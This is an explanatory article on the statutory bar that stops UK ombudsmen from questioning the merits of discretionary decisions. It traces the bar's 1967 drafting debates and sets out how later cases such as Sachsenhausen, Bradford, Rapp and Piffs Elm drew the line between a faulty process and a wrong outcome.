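# The bar on ombudsmen questioning the merits of discretionary decisions

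## The ombudsman's office and the rule against judging merits

An ombudsman is an independent official who investigates complaints that a public body has treated someone badly. Sweden appointed the first in 1809. Denmark adapted the idea in 1955, and Norway and New Zealand took it up a few years later. Ombudsmen read the files, question the people involved and report on what went wrong. They recommend a remedy, such as an apology, a payment or a fresh decision, but usually cannot order one.

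The *Parliamentary Commissioner Act 1967* created Britain's national ombudsman, whose legal title is still Parliamentary Commissioner for Administration. Since 1 October 2026 the public name has been the Public Service Ombudsman. The office explains in *A new name for a new chapter* (2026) that the previous name, Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, confused many people, and that the service stays the same. In a recent year the office considered more than 43,000 complaints on matters from driving licences and child maintenance to immigration and hospital care, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman unveils new five-year strategy*. Anyone complaining about a government department must still ask a Member of Parliament to pass the complaint on, unless it concerns their experience as a victim of crime.

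Under section 5 of the Act, a complainant must claim to have suffered injustice as a result of maladministration, which is fault in the way a public body acts or decides. Parliament deliberately left both "injustice" and "maladministration" undefined. Richard Crossman, the minister who introduced the bill, gave only a list of examples of maladministration, from bias to arbitrariness. He said in the same speech (Hansard, 1966) that a citizen's outrage at unfair or incompetent treatment was enough to count as injustice, even without financial loss.

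Under section 12(3) of the Act, the ombudsman may not question the merits of a discretionary decision that a department took without maladministration. This rule is the merits bar. A decision is discretionary if officials had the power to choose between two or more lawful courses. Its merits are whether it was right, wise or fair, as distinct from whether officials made it properly.

### One decision, three questions

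Lord Gardiner, the Lord Chancellor and minister responsible for the courts, gave the House of Lords an example in February 1967 (Hansard, 1967). The Ministry of Health supplied invalid carriages, small vehicles for people with permanent injuries, and a civil servant decided who got one. In his example, the ministry refuses a carriage to a badly injured man whose neighbour has one despite being much less badly hurt, and the man complains.

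Whether the refusal was lawful depends on what powers the ministry had and whether it kept within them. If the law entitled everyone with his injury to a carriage, the refusal broke the law and a court could say so. If the ministry could lawfully either grant or refuse him one, it had a discretion.

To decide whether the refusal was properly made, an investigator looks at what happened inside the ministry. Gardiner thought it "wildly unlikely" that the neighbour had bribed the civil servant or was a friend of his, but either would be a fault. A more ordinary possibility was that two civil servants had handled the two applications and had read an ambiguous instruction from the head of the department differently.

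The ministry may have preferred to give carriages to people who could hold a job if they had a way to get to it, ahead of people too badly injured to work at all. Gardiner found that sensible, but someone else might think the worst injured should come first. Reading the file won't settle which view is right, because the two sides can agree about everything in it.

These cases look identical to the complainant, who knows only that he was refused and his neighbour was not. Gardiner concluded that half the time the ombudsman would not know whether a complaint involved maladministration until he had looked into it. The three questions also sometimes overlap. A bribe makes a decision unlawful as well as improper, and a court may quash a decision for unreasonableness, meaning that no reasonable authority could have made it. Section 5(2) of the Act deals with the overlap by sending most people who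 have a remedy in a court or tribunal there. The ombudsman may step in only if it would be unreasonable to expect them to use that remedy.

The courts have drawn much the same line between how a decision is made and its merits. In a 2000 judgment, available on the free case-law database BAILII, the Court of Appeal repeated a passage from Professor Wade's textbook on administrative law. According to that passage, maladministration covers "the manner in which a decision is reached or discretion is exercised" but not the merits of either.

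### The wording of section 12(3)

The merits bar is a single sentence, and most of its phrases matter.

The provision begins "It is hereby declared", which presents the bar as a statement of what was already so. Ministers maintained throughout the bill's passage that the word "maladministration" already implied this limit and that they were only spelling it out.

Under the provision, nothing in the Act "authorises or requires" the ombudsman to challenge certain discretionary decisions on their merits. The ombudsman's powers all come from statute, so the office cannot do what the statute does not authorise. The phrase therefore works as a prohibition, although its wording is milder. Because the Act does not require the ombudsman to take up the merits either, a complainant cannot insist on it.

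The ombudsman may investigate a discretionary decision but may not "question the merits" of it. The ombudsman may call for every paper that led up to the decision, interview the minister and describe in the report what happened. A government minister confirmed in the Commons that the report could even identify which level of the department had made the decision. But the ombudsman may not say that a different choice would have been better. Gardiner gave the example of siting a new town, saying that the ombudsman should express no opinion on whether it goes to place A or place B.

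The next phrase limits the bar to "a decision taken without maladministration". In the Lords debate of 7 March 1967, Viscount Colville of Culross, a Conservative peer, took this to mean that the merits are closed if there is no maladministration, but that a decision reached through maladministration is open to challenge, as is the fault itself (Hansard, 1967). Gardiner agreed. The Act does not state the second point, so a reader has to infer it from the condition.

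Finally, the decision must come from "a government department or other authority", acting "in the exercise of a discretion vested in that department or authority". The bar protects only choices that the body itself had the power to make. If fixed rules settle the answer, as when a pension depends only on age and years of contributions, a wrong figure is a mistake, and section 12(3) does not protect it.

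The Act bars the ombudsman from questioning the merits of a discretionary decision only if it was taken "without maladministration". If an official refused the injured man a carriage without opening his medical report, the ombudsman could find maladministration in that failure, and the bar would no longer apply to the refusal. If the Act omitted the words "without maladministration", the ombudsman could still criticise the failure to read the report but could not question the refusal itself.

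The words "without maladministration" also leave the ombudsman to decide whether the bar applies, which is possible only at the end of an investigation, once the ombudsman has decided whether there was maladministration. Sir Lionel Heald, a former Attorney General who had fought the earlier draft, told the Commons that this was the essence of the change. He was not sure whether maladministration was a question of fact or of opinion, but he was content to leave it to the holder of the office.

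Other UK ombudsmen work under similar limits. For local councils in England, section 24A of the Local Government Act 1974 contains the power to investigate and section 34(3) contains the merits bar. Separate statutes, each with a merits clause, govern the ombudsmen for Scotland (the Scottish Public Services Ombudsman Act 2002), Wales (the Public Services Ombudsman (Wales) Act 2019), Northern Ireland (the Public Services Ombudsman Act (Northern Ireland) 2016) and the health service in England (the Health Service Commissioners Act 1993). The clauses differ, most importantly in health care, where the bar does not cover decisions that rest on clinical judgement.

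### From the Whyatt report to the White Paper

The idea behind the bar is older than the Act. In 1957 an official committee under Sir Oliver Franks reported on tribunals and inquiries. According to The Spectator's *Ombudsman for Britain?* (1961), Franks had dealt with disputes for which some quasi-judicial machinery already existed. In the remaining disputes, a citizen could only seek publicity, through the press or a question in Parliament. JUSTICE, an all-party association of lawyers, set out to fill the gap and appointed Sir John Whyatt, a former Chief Justice of Singapore, as director of research. His report appeared in October 1961. Fifty years later, Ann Abraham's *The Parliamentary Ombudsmen and Administrative Justice*, the published lecture of a serving ombudsman, credited Whyatt's report with bringing the institution to Britain.

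Whyatt divided complaints into two groups and proposed a different body for each. Citizens who disagreed with how an official had used a discretion, even though the official had acted properly, would be able to appeal to an independent tribunal. The Council on Tribunals, a supervisory body that had come out of the Franks report, would look for areas of government where no appeal existed, and a new general tribunal would hear the miscellaneous cases left over. A Parliamentary Commissioner would deal with complaints of official misconduct or incompetence. Whyatt kept complaints about merits away from the Commissioner because tribunals were expected to hear them.

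The Conservative government rejected both proposals in November 1962. It argued that more tribunals would make administration slow and inflexible, and that a commissioner would interfere with the "prompt and efficient dispatch of public business" (Hansard, 1962). It also held that neither proposal was compatible with ministers' responsibility to Parliament.

When Labour promised a commissioner at the 1964 election, some of its leaders had a broader role in mind than Whyatt did. In a *New Statesman* article of September 1964, which Heald later quoted, a future Foreign Secretary wrote that the commissioner would handle cases in which every official had acted properly and the outcome was still "absurd or unjust". The new government set out its formal plans in a White Paper in October 1965, which limited the commissioner to faults in administration. He would not criticise policy, and he would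 examine a discretionary decision only if it appeared to have been "affected by a fault in administration".

In other respects the government went further than Whyatt. He would have let ministers veto an investigation and would have kept internal minutes from the commissioner. The bill dropped the veto, gave the commissioner access to the minutes, and stopped ministers from withholding documents from the commissioner on grounds of public interest, as they usually could in court. The ombudsman would thus have a very wide power to investigate, much wider than the power to judge.

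### How the clause moved

The bill that Crossman presented on 18 October 1966 contained nothing about discretion, but he said in his speech that the scheme excluded any discretionary decision "properly exercised", which the complainant disliked but could not fault for how it was made. Opposition lawyers answered that if the government meant this, it should make this clear in the bill. To force it to do so, they proposed two contradictory amendments in committee, one allowing the ombudsman to investigate discretionary decisions and one forbidding it.

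The government responded in January 1967 by adding a subsection to clause 5. Under the text recorded in Hansard, nothing in "this section" was to authorise or require the Commissioner to "review by way of appeal" any discretionary decision. Niall MacDermot, the Treasury minister in charge, called the change largely a matter of drafting. He explained that the words "by way of appeal" were included so that the ombudsman could still investigate complaints that officials had not followed proper procedures in reaching a decision.

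Sir John Hobson, another former Attorney General, read it differently. He argued that "discretion" means only liberty of choice, which departments exercise constantly. A minister chooses whom to consult, which other departments to ask and how far to inquire. If each of those choices counted as a discretion, the minister could answer every question about procedure by saying that he had decided to do things that way. Emlyn Hooson, a Liberal, expected civil servants to use the subsection to protect themselves and to delay investigations for weeks while everyone argued about it. The Commons passed the subsection by 156 votes to 92.

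The press criticised the subsection, and *The Economist* urged the Lords to reject the whole bill. Gardiner at first defended the subsection in the Lords, saying the newspapers had misunderstood it. According to Hansard, Lord Harlech, for the Conservatives, called it "a loophole as large as the Round Tower of Windsor".

By 21 February Gardiner had changed his mind about the drafting, though not about the policy. His reasoning, in Hansard's *Parliamentary Commissioner Bill*, was based on the subsection's position. The heading printed beside clause 5 was "Matters subject to investigation", and the rest of the clause concerned what the ombudsman could and could not investigate. A civil servant who found a subsection about discretion there would naturally conclude that it also excluded certain matters from investigation. He could then tell the ombudsman that no investigation could begin because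 the case involved a discretion. If the subsection was meant only to stop the ombudsman overruling a decision after finding no fault, Gardiner said, he would have expected to see it near clause 10, which dealt with reports at the end of an investigation.

On 7 March the Lords accordingly struck the subsection out of clause 5 and added the present wording to clause 12.

| | January 1967 | March 1967 |
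|---|---|---|
| Place in the bill | Clause 5, on matters subject to investigation | Clause 12, on interpretation |
| What the ombudsman may not do | "review by way of appeal" | "question the merits" |
| Decisions protected | Any taken in the exercise of a discretion | Those taken in the exercise of a discretion and without maladministration |

Lord Airedale, a Liberal, wanted to add that the decision must also have been taken "in good faith". He feared that "maladministration" might cover only how papers were collected, and not how carefully the decision-maker then considered them. Gardiner assured him that the word certainly included bad faith, and objected that naming bad faith here would lead lawyers to argue that "maladministration" excluded it elsewhere. Airedale withdrew his amendment. Colville thought a rule this important deserved its own clause instead of a place among the "ragtag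 and bobtail of definitions". Gardiner promised to consider this, but the rule is still the third subsection of the interpretation section, below the definitions of words such as "officer" and "tribunal".

The Commons accepted the change on 15 March (Hansard, 1967). MacDermot insisted that the government's intention had never varied, and the record supports him, since the White Paper, Crossman's speech and the final text all make the same exception for decisions affected by a fault. But Heald's reply is also fair, because courts at that time gave no weight to a minister's explanation, and the January text did not contain the exception. On a strict reading, the January text could have stopped an inquiry before it started. The final version cannot do this, because the bar applies only after the inquiry is over.

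### The case for the rule, and the case against

Hardly anyone in Parliament wanted the ombudsman to rehear every decision. Gardiner called such an ombudsman a "one-man court of appeal", and Harlech, for the opposition, agreed that this would make government impossible. The argument was that Parliament had given the power to decide to the minister. Gardiner gave the example of the Board of Trade, which decided who could start an insurance business. Two honest people might differ about an applicant. In a later debate, also in Hansard (1967), he said that letting the ombudsman overturn the decision would only substitute one man's opinion for another's.

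Gardiner added that a minister might choose scheme A because scheme B would cost another £3 million, and that an ombudsman who preferred scheme B would in effect be overriding the budget. This point rests on a broader argument about expertise, which ministers mostly left unstated. A department sees all the applicants and competing claims on its funds, whereas an ombudsman sees only the person who complained.

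Another argument for the rule was that ministers are accountable to Parliament for their choices. Michael English, a Labour MP, thought that a discretionary decision was ultimately political and that MPs were the proper people to question it. The ombudsman could help them by reporting who had made the decision.

The remaining reason was workload. MacDermot said reviewing the whole field of discretionary decisions would need an enormous staff. Gardiner noted that no country of more than six million people had yet tried an ombudsman, and Britain had fifty million. Members of Parliament were already dealing with 250,000 to 300,000 constituents' problems a year.

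The comparison with a court of appeal is the weakest of these reasons, because an appeal court can replace the decision under appeal and the British ombudsman cannot. Gardiner himself had told the Lords that the office would have no executive power. A minister could still disagree with an adverse opinion on the merits and defend the decision in Parliament. The comparison is a good reason for an ombudsman not to prefer one reasonable view to another lightly, but it doesn't justify staying silent about a decision nobody could defend.

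Accountability to Parliament seemed weak to backbench MPs. Daniel Awdry, a Conservative MP and solicitor, described a constituent who lost a planning appeal after waiting five months for a hearing and another five for the result. Whenever Awdry wrote to the minister, he was told that there was no power to look at the matter again. Going to court was slow and expensive, and few people did.

Whyatt's division was the best justification for the rule, and the government invoked it repeatedly. But the government had carried out only part of his plan for appeals. Parliament had widened the supervisory role of the Council on Tribunals, but Gardiner acknowledged in February 1967 that nobody had yet even proposed a constitution for the general appeal tribunal. Neither the ombudsman nor any tribunal could therefore consider the merits of many discretionary decisions.

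That gap explains why critics charged so bitterly that the government had created an office with almost nothing to do. Lord Wade, a Liberal, repeated the complaint that it was setting up an "ombudsmouse". Quintin Hogg, a senior Conservative, called the scheme a "swiz", his old school's word for a swindle. He argued that nothing would be left for the ombudsman once policy, matters needing new legislation and discretionary decisions were excluded. Heald said that almost every decision that causes real hardship is a discretionary one. MacDermot replied that Hogg had belonged to the government that rejected the same proposal in 1962 on the ground that it would hold up public business, an objection that is hard to reconcile with his claim that the office would have nothing to do.

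Much of this criticism, but not all of it, was aimed at the January text. Hobson welcomed the final wording but also described it as limiting the ombudsman to "a miniscule number of cases". Gardiner's insurance example suggests that Hobson overstated the limit. The ombudsman could not say that the Board of Trade ought to have licensed the applicant, but he could cross-examine its President and report that the refusal rested on a single doubtful source, that nobody had checked it, and that the minister had not been shown relevant documents that were in the building. Findings of that kind would embarrass any department. Nobody could know in 1967 how often they would arise, because that depended on how ombudsmen would interpret "maladministration".

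The critics had a better point about decisions with no such flaw. Wade told the Lords about a blind woman who relied on a guide dog to get to her job at a telephone exchange. She asked for a tax allowance for the dog's keep. The authorities refused because the cost of travelling to work is not deductible and the dog only took her there and back. They gave way after a long correspondence. Every official had followed the rules, but the result was inhumane. Wade proposed letting the ombudsman review a discretionary decision if "no reasonable person" with all the facts would have made it. He withdrew the amendment when Gardiner promised to redraft the clause, but the new version did not include his test.

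Lord Reay, another Liberal, tried again on 7 March. His amendment would have stated that an arbitrary and unreasonable decision could be "maladministration" even if officials had followed the correct procedures. He had in mind cases where no file was lost and no instruction disobeyed, and where the only explanation might be some quirk in an official's mind. He argued that this test was harder to meet than mere disagreement and would not turn the ombudsman into a court of appeal. Colville thought the ombudsman could intervene in some of these cases anyway, and that a partial definition would only narrow a usefully vague word. But he admitted that it might be very hard to tell a perverse decision from one the ombudsman simply disagreed with. Gardiner objected that the amendment would let the ombudsman step in after finding no maladministration. Reay answered that he was no longer sure the government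 meant such cases to be covered, and put the amendment to the House, which rejected it.

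## How an ombudsman examines the making of a decision

Parliament left the ombudsman to work out what counted as maladministration. Sir Edmund Compton, who took up the new office in April 1967, told MPs the following year that "nobody can define maladministration in plain terms" (quoted in Wheare, 1973, *Maladministration and Its Remedies*). He worked from examples instead of writing a definition, and said openly that he used Crossman's list as a guide. The full list was "bias, neglect, inattention, delay, incompetence, ineptitude, perversity, turpitude, arbitrariness and so on".

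Sir William Armstrong, the head of the civil service, gave MPs a more concrete list in 1968. It included losing papers, leaving a letter unanswered, misleading a citizen about his legal position, giving ambiguous instructions to the official who applies a rule, getting the facts wrong, and ignoring facts the department should have considered. An investigator can find most of these in a file without judging the decision. Crossman's "perversity" and "arbitrariness", however, may describe the decision itself.

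Compton explained his practice in his first report to Parliament (HC 6 of 1967-68, paragraph 35), which Wheare quotes. He investigated "the administrative processes attendant on the discretionary decision", such as how officials collected the evidence and presented the case to the minister. If he found a defect there that had harmed the complainant, he asked whether reviewing the decision might put things right. If he found no such defect, he left the decision alone, even in an extreme case where it had caused "manifest hardship".

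Compton was uncomfortable with this strict reading of the merits bar. In the same report he admitted that it was difficult to separate the quality of a decision from that of the procedure behind it, and that complainants found the distinction far from satisfactory. He asked for advice from the select committee of MPs that examined his reports, and later in 1968 it told him that he might infer a fault from a very bad decision. He had already finished his first big case by then, and it shows how much he could do without that advice.

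### The order of an investigation

Compton named two stages, collecting the evidence and presenting it. Armstrong's examples and later cases fill in the rest. An investigator can follow a decision through in roughly the order in which officials made it:

1. **Power.** What did the law or the scheme allow the body to decide, and did its officials know? An official who believes that the rules leave him no choice will never think about using a discretion.
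2. **Evidence.** What did officials collect, and what could they easily have collected but did not? Did they check it?
3. **Submission.** What did the person who made the decision actually see? A summary can leave out the one page that matters.
4. **Weighing.** Did the decision-maker consider everything relevant and leave out everything irrelevant?
5. **Reasons.** What did anyone write down at the time?
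6. **Consistency.** Did people in the same position get the same treatment, and if not, does the file explain why?

The merits bar matters most at the fourth step. An ombudsman can report that an official ignored a doctor's letter, but if the official read and understood the letter and decided that the cost of treatment mattered more, the ombudsman cannot question that judgement. An ombudsman also has to be careful when checking for consistency, because officials may treat two people differently while applying the same rule correctly to both.

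The ombudsman can reconstruct how a decision was made because he has the power to call for papers and question ministers. This power covers everything except the proceedings of the Cabinet and its committees. He must let the head of the department, and anyone else involved, answer the allegations.

An ombudsman can find some faults, such as delay, from the dates alone. One planning appeal that Compton's successor examined in 1971 took 65 weeks, against an average of about 42. The ombudsman could establish that without considering whether the minister was right to dismiss the appeal. But the delay was partly beyond the control of the officials handling the file. According to Wheare, appeals had risen from 6,000 to 8,000 in a year, and the department had 200 inspectors and needed 30 more.

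### The Sachsenhausen case

In 1964 West Germany agreed to pay £1 million to compensate British victims of Nazi persecution. The negotiators had settled on an estimate of 2,000 possible claimants, according to O'Hara's study of government files, *The Parliamentary Commissioner for Administration, the Foreign Office and the Sachsenhausen case* (2010). About 4,000 people applied and a quarter succeeded, according to the BBC's *National Archives*.

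Rab Butler, the Conservative Foreign Secretary, approved the eligibility test. A claimant who showed that the Germans had held him in a concentration camp qualified without having to prove how they had treated him there. Any other claimant had to show that the Germans had held him in conditions comparable to a concentration camp's, and describe those conditions in detail. Ordinary prisoners of war did not qualify, however badly their captors had treated them. Butler also decided that Foreign Office officials should share out the money. As Crossman later explained in Hansard (1968), the alternative was a claims commission that would have considered each case judicially and might have taken years.

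The Foreign Office refused compensation to twelve men who had been prisoners at Sachsenhausen, near Berlin, or to the families of those who had died. The twelve included Group Captain Harry Day and Flight-Lieutenant Sydney Dowse, who had repeatedly escaped from German camps; Captain Sigismund Payne Best, an intelligence officer whom the Germans had kidnapped on the Dutch border in 1939; and four Irish soldiers whom the Germans had hoped to use against Britain. The guards had kept some in the *Sonderlager*, a special enclosure of huts, and others in the *Zellenbau*, a punishment block of cells. Officials decided that both places were outside the concentration camp proper, and that conditions in them had been much better than inside it.

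The officials thought they had firm evidence. Peter Churchill, one of the twelve, had published a memoir describing his surprise at finding himself in a quiet enclosure among pine trees. Best had written that his cell was "a sheltered haven of peace" compared with the horrors he sometimes saw outside it. Statements that Day, Dowse and another prisoner made on their release in 1945 also suggested that they had been some way from the main compound, and a Foreign Office memorandum mentioned cheese, pilchards and caviar.

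This evidence was weaker than it looked. Churchill had been in the *Sonderlager* and knew nothing about the cells. Best made clear in his book that he thought he had been inside the main gates throughout. The 1945 statements were intelligence reports, and Sir Arthur Vere Harvey, a Conservative MP, told the Commons that the men had been in no fit state to write them. The survivors could have explained all this, but officials never interviewed them.

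Airey Neave, a Conservative MP who had escaped from the German prison at Colditz, took up the case in October 1965. He gave the Foreign Office plans of the camp and an aerial photograph that showed where the cells were. Ministers still said that the men had been outside the camp. George Brown, who became Foreign Secretary in August 1966, was sympathetic at first and noted that the refusal looked "a bit legalistic", but after going through the papers three times he came to the same conclusion as his predecessors. Neave repeatedly asked for an independent inquiry, and more than 350 MPs signed a motion supporting one. In 1967 he and his allies turned to the new ombudsman.

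Compton set up an office inside the department that had handled the claims and spent six and a half months on the case. O'Hara found that one official felt his interview had been "something between an interrogation and an inquisition".

Compton concluded that officials had relied on partial and largely irrelevant information in deciding where the men had been. The photograph showed the cell block inside the main part of the camp. The position of the *Sonderlager* was less clear, but Compton thought it decisive that the same commandant had run the whole site as a single unit. If the men had been in the camp, they were entitled to compensation under the test, whatever their living conditions.

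He also criticised what officials had told ministers. Only two British servicemen had survived the main compound. The guards had treated one, Sergeant Kemp, very badly, while the other, Captain Starr, had spent his time painting huts. Starr received compensation because he had been in the main compound. Colonel Richard Stevens, one of the twelve, had spent six months in handcuffs day and night, and Best's weight had fallen from twelve stone to eight, but the Foreign Office had refused to compensate either of them. Compton argued that ministers should have known about Starr, because the comparison might have led them to interpret the rules differently.

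The head of the Foreign Office, Sir Paul Gore-Booth, replied that Starr had been in the camp and the twelve had not. This would have been a good answer if the officials had been right about where the cells were. The test was supposed to treat people inside and outside the camp differently, so the contrast with Starr would have shown only that the test was harsh. Once the photograph showed that the cells were inside the camp, the contrast became evidence of unequal treatment.

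Compton also found fault with how the department responded when Neave challenged it. Officials had held on to evidence that supported their decision and disregarded the rest. For instance, they had used Kemp's account of the main compound to dismiss what other prisoners said about Sachsenhausen. Richard Wood, speaking for the Opposition, thought this caused more disquiet than the original refusal, which had at least been a sincere attempt to apply a difficult test. Compton found that the men had suffered injustice because the rejection, and the terms in which the Foreign Office had defended it, had damaged their reputations.

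### Process fault or wrong answer?

Brown told the Commons on 5 February 1968 that the government would pay, at a cost of about £25,000, but he did not accept that there had been any maladministration. He said that he had read every paper on the file, that no official had misled him, and that the case was "an issue of judgment". He saw no reason why Compton's judgment should be better than that of the several ministers who had looked at the same question. He was paying because he had helped to create the ombudsman's office and thought it would be wrong to reject its view. When an MP asked three days later whether the government accepted the finding of maladministration, a junior minister answered that he had nothing to add (Hansard, 1968).

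Douglas Houghton, who had chaired the Cabinet committee that planned the office, replied that Brown had misunderstood what an ombudsman does. He said Compton had reported "defects in the administrative procedure" that led to the decision, and had not substituted his own judgment for a minister's. But Crossman, closing the debate for the government, described the finding about the location of the cells as one of "faulty judgment" on a question twenty years old.

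Both accounts are partly right. Compton did say that the Foreign Office had got the answer wrong. But whether a building stands inside a camp is a question of fact, and the merits bar protects only discretionary decisions. Whether conditions in the cells were "comparable" to those in a concentration camp did call for judgment, but Compton's reasoning did not depend on it. He also accepted the Foreign Office's view that he had no authority to question the merits of the two-part test, although he made it clear that the test had produced some extraordinary results.

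The finding about the process did not depend on the photograph either. Even if the photograph had shown the cells outside the wire, officials would still have judged conditions there partly from the memoir of a man who had never been in the cells, without speaking to the men who had. The photograph did not settle the position of the *Sonderlager* prisoners, so in their cases the criticism of the evidence officials used is more secure than the conclusion that the decision was wrong.

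Brown's best point was that he had read the whole file, since a misleading summary does little harm if the minister reads everything. But nobody had carried out the interviews, so the file did not include them. Michael Winstanley, a Liberal MP, made a similar point about Brown's predecessors. He said that a decision becomes no more valid when several ministers take it one after another, because each may simply be repeating the last. Brown replied to Neave that he had met some of the men himself, but Neave recalled that they had not discussed in detail where in the camp the men had been.

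Wheare thought the case established the office's reputation. O'Hara adds that Compton and his immediate successors afterwards retreated a little from the more controversial individual complaints.

### The Bradford case

Unlike the Foreign Office, which let Compton investigate and argued with him afterwards, Bradford council went to court to stop its local ombudsman from investigating. The Court of Appeal decided the case, *Regina v. Local Commissioner for Administration, Ex parte Bradford Metropolitan City Council*, in 1978 (reported 1979). A mother had complained about the council after it took her children into care. She had applied to the courts without success, and the children's foster parents had begun adoption proceedings. The judges had to consider whether she had identified any maladministration, and whether she was really complaining about the merits of the council's decisions.

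Lord Denning, who presided, wanted to use Crossman's list, but judges could not then consult Hansard, so he read it in Professor Wade's textbook, which quoted it. In the extract from his judgment published by the Legal Action Group, a British legal charity, he distinguished the manner of a decision from its merits and set out what an ombudsman may do. An ombudsman may inquire whether there was maladministration. If he finds none, "he must go no further", and he may not even hint at whether the decision was right. If he finds some, he can ask whether anyone suffered injustice as a result.

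Denning stated the bar strictly, but according to Oxford University Press's case notes, the court ruled against the council and refused to prohibit the investigation. It held that a complainant must identify the action she is complaining about, but need not say what kind of fault lay behind it. This is sensible, because someone outside the council can seldom know whether a file was lost or a report went unread. Lord Gardiner had made much the same point in 1967.

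Lord Justice Eveleigh, sitting with Denning, held that a faulty decision may amount to maladministration. This is hard to reconcile with Denning's account unless "faulty" refers to how the council reached the decision. The judges could let the investigation go ahead without resolving the point. The case did establish that a public body cannot use the merits bar to prevent an inquiry merely because the complainant also dislikes the outcome.

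### Judging a decision by what was known at the time

An ombudsman may investigate a decision years after it was made, when its outcome is known. In the High Court case *Rapp v The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman* (2015), Mrs Justice Andrews considered how much hindsight an ombudsman may use.

David Rapp was qualified to assess trainees for vocational awards and worked for a company that trained healthcare staff. He complained to Edexcel, the body that had awarded his qualification, that the company was asking him to assess work he did not feel competent to judge. Edexcel found nothing wrong with the company, and in March 2010 it cancelled Rapp's qualification based on his own statement, so he could no longer work as an assessor. He complained to Ofqual, which regulates awarding bodies in England, and an Ofqual official discussed the matter with Edexcel by telephone. Neither side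 made a note of the call. Edexcel later said the official had agreed with its decision to withdraw the qualification, but the official said he had believed Rapp wanted to give it up.

The ombudsman had the power to investigate Ofqual but not Edexcel, which is a private company. She found that Ofqual's failure to record the conversation was serious enough to be maladministration. She made the same finding about its delays, and about an internal review that had muddled the dates and wrongly accepted part of the blame for Edexcel's decision. But she did not find fault with the official's advice, because there was too little evidence of what he had said.

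The result is awkward because Ofqual's failure to keep a record also removed the best evidence of whether it had given wrong advice, which Rapp's barrister pointed out would have been far more serious. But to decide whether the advice was wrong, the ombudsman would have had to guess which of two honest witnesses remembered the call correctly.

Rapp argued in court that the ombudsman had made an error of law because an awarding body could not cancel a qualification, even at the holder's request. Andrews dismissed his claim. She drew eight propositions from earlier cases, including a case about a new stand at Liverpool's football ground.

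An ombudsman has no duty to decide legal questions. Maladministration and unlawfulness are different concepts, and either can exist without the other. An ombudsman is therefore not tied to the tests that a court would apply.

The ombudsman chooses and explains the standard of conduct to apply, and a court will accept it unless it is unreasonable. But a court will intervene if the ombudsman announces one standard and then fails to apply it. The ombudsman alone decides whether the facts amount to maladministration or injustice, and a court will interfere with that conclusion only if it is irrational. Judges should read an ombudsman's report fairly and as a whole, without picking over each phrase as they would in a statute.

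The ombudsman must judge a public body's conduct on the information it had at the time, even if it now seems obvious that the body got something wrong. Andrews added that a mistake of law is not necessarily maladministration either, especially if the law was not straightforward and the mistake was understandable for a layman.

The rule against hindsight is best understood as protecting officials who made reasonable inquiries and still missed something. Taken too literally, it would reward officials for not making inquiries. The Foreign Office could have said that in 1965 it had only the memoirs and the old statements, and that it had decided reasonably on those. But it also knew then that it had not spoken to the claimants, most of whom were alive and easy to find. An ombudsman can criticise that omission without hindsight. And when ministers defended the refusal in 1967, the department already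 had Neave's photograph.

### A discretion that nobody considered

Officials may also fail to make a choice because they do not notice or accept that they have one. This is among the clearest process faults, since an ombudsman can criticise it without taking a view on what the officials should have chosen. The High Court's *Piffs Elm Limited v Commission for Local Administration in England* (2022) shows how it can go wrong.

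Piffs Elm, a developer, made three similar planning applications to Tewkesbury council. The council refused the first two in 2016. When the company prepared the third, it asked the council to waive the fee. The council saw no justification for doing so and warned that it might decline to determine the application at all, as the law allows when a council has already refused more than one like it. The company paid the £41,244 fee, and the council declined to determine the application. In November 2016 a judge found an appearance of bias in the second refusal, because the planning officer who had recommended it was married to an employee of a rival developer. The company then asked for its money back, but the council refused.

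The local ombudsman changed his mind several times over five draft reports. In August 2019 he found the council at fault because it had not considered using its discretion to refund the fee. He did not say that it should have paid. He thought the injustice was that the company could not know whether it would have received a refund if the council had considered one. He recommended that the council review the case and decide.

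Compton would have recognised this as a finding about process, but it assumed that the council had a discretion, which the council's lawyers denied. The planning legislation gives no express power to refund a fee in these circumstances, and no court had ruled on whether the power existed. After taking legal advice, the ombudsman withdrew his report and reopened the investigation. His second report, in February 2021, found no fault. He said that there were respectable arguments on both sides of the legal question, that it was not his job to settle it, and that a council is not at fault for getting the law wrong if it has reasonable arguments for its position.

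Piffs Elm relied on the rule against hindsight. The council had not mentioned any lack of power when it refused the refund in 2016, or when it rejected the company's complaints in early 2017. It first raised the point in November 2017, in its response to the ombudsman. Mrs Justice Heather Williams did not accept this argument. She held that an ombudsman does not have to confine a public body to the reasons it gave at the time, although a court may do so. She also read the rule in *Rapp* as a rule about fault that does not restrict what an ombudsman may consider in deciding whether anyone suffered injustice.

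This leaves the company with a fair grievance. Neither the ombudsman nor the judge decided that the council had no power to refund the fee. If it had none, considering a refund would have been pointless and the company lost nothing. The second report cleared the council because the argument that it had no power was respectable, though nothing suggested that anyone at the council had relied on that argument when refusing the refund. Someone judging only how the council made its decision in 2016 might reasonably have preferred the first report.

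In May 2023 the Court of Appeal took a different view, holding that the ombudsman had no power to withdraw his first report, according to Local Government Lawyer's *The power to withdraw under scrutiny in the Court of Appeal*. It still dismissed the developer's appeal. 11KBW, a set of barristers' chambers, took the wider lesson to be that purely legal questions are for a court. An ombudsman can therefore safely criticise a failure to consider a discretion that clearly exists, but if its existence is disputed, the complainant may have to go to court first, which is expensive and may not be worth it for £41,244.

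The ombudsman's task is much easier where a council has a clear duty to review something. In a complaint against Wokingham council, which the Legal Action Group summarises, the local ombudsman found maladministration because the council had not reviewed a resident's care home placement at least once a year. The council had also failed to respond adequately when her daughter raised concerns. As a result, the resident had about three years of inadequate care and lost a significant amount of weight. The ombudsman could find fault without deciding whether the council had been right to choose that home.

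## Inferring a fault from a very bad decision

In the Wokingham case, the local ombudsman identified reviews that the council should have held but didn't. Sir Edmund Compton had turned to the select committee because of complaints in which he could find no such lapse, but the decision still looked terrible.

The Commons had set up the committee only in November 1967, and the Act does not mention it. Its members questioned witnesses from several departments and reported in 1968 (HC 350 of 1967-68, paragraph 14). They said they were not encouraging Compton to substitute his own decision for the government's. But their advice, the bad decision extension, was that if a decision seemed to him "thoroughly bad in quality", "judged by its effect upon the aggrieved person", he might infer from that alone "an element of maladministration" in how officials had taken it. He could then ask the department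 for a review.

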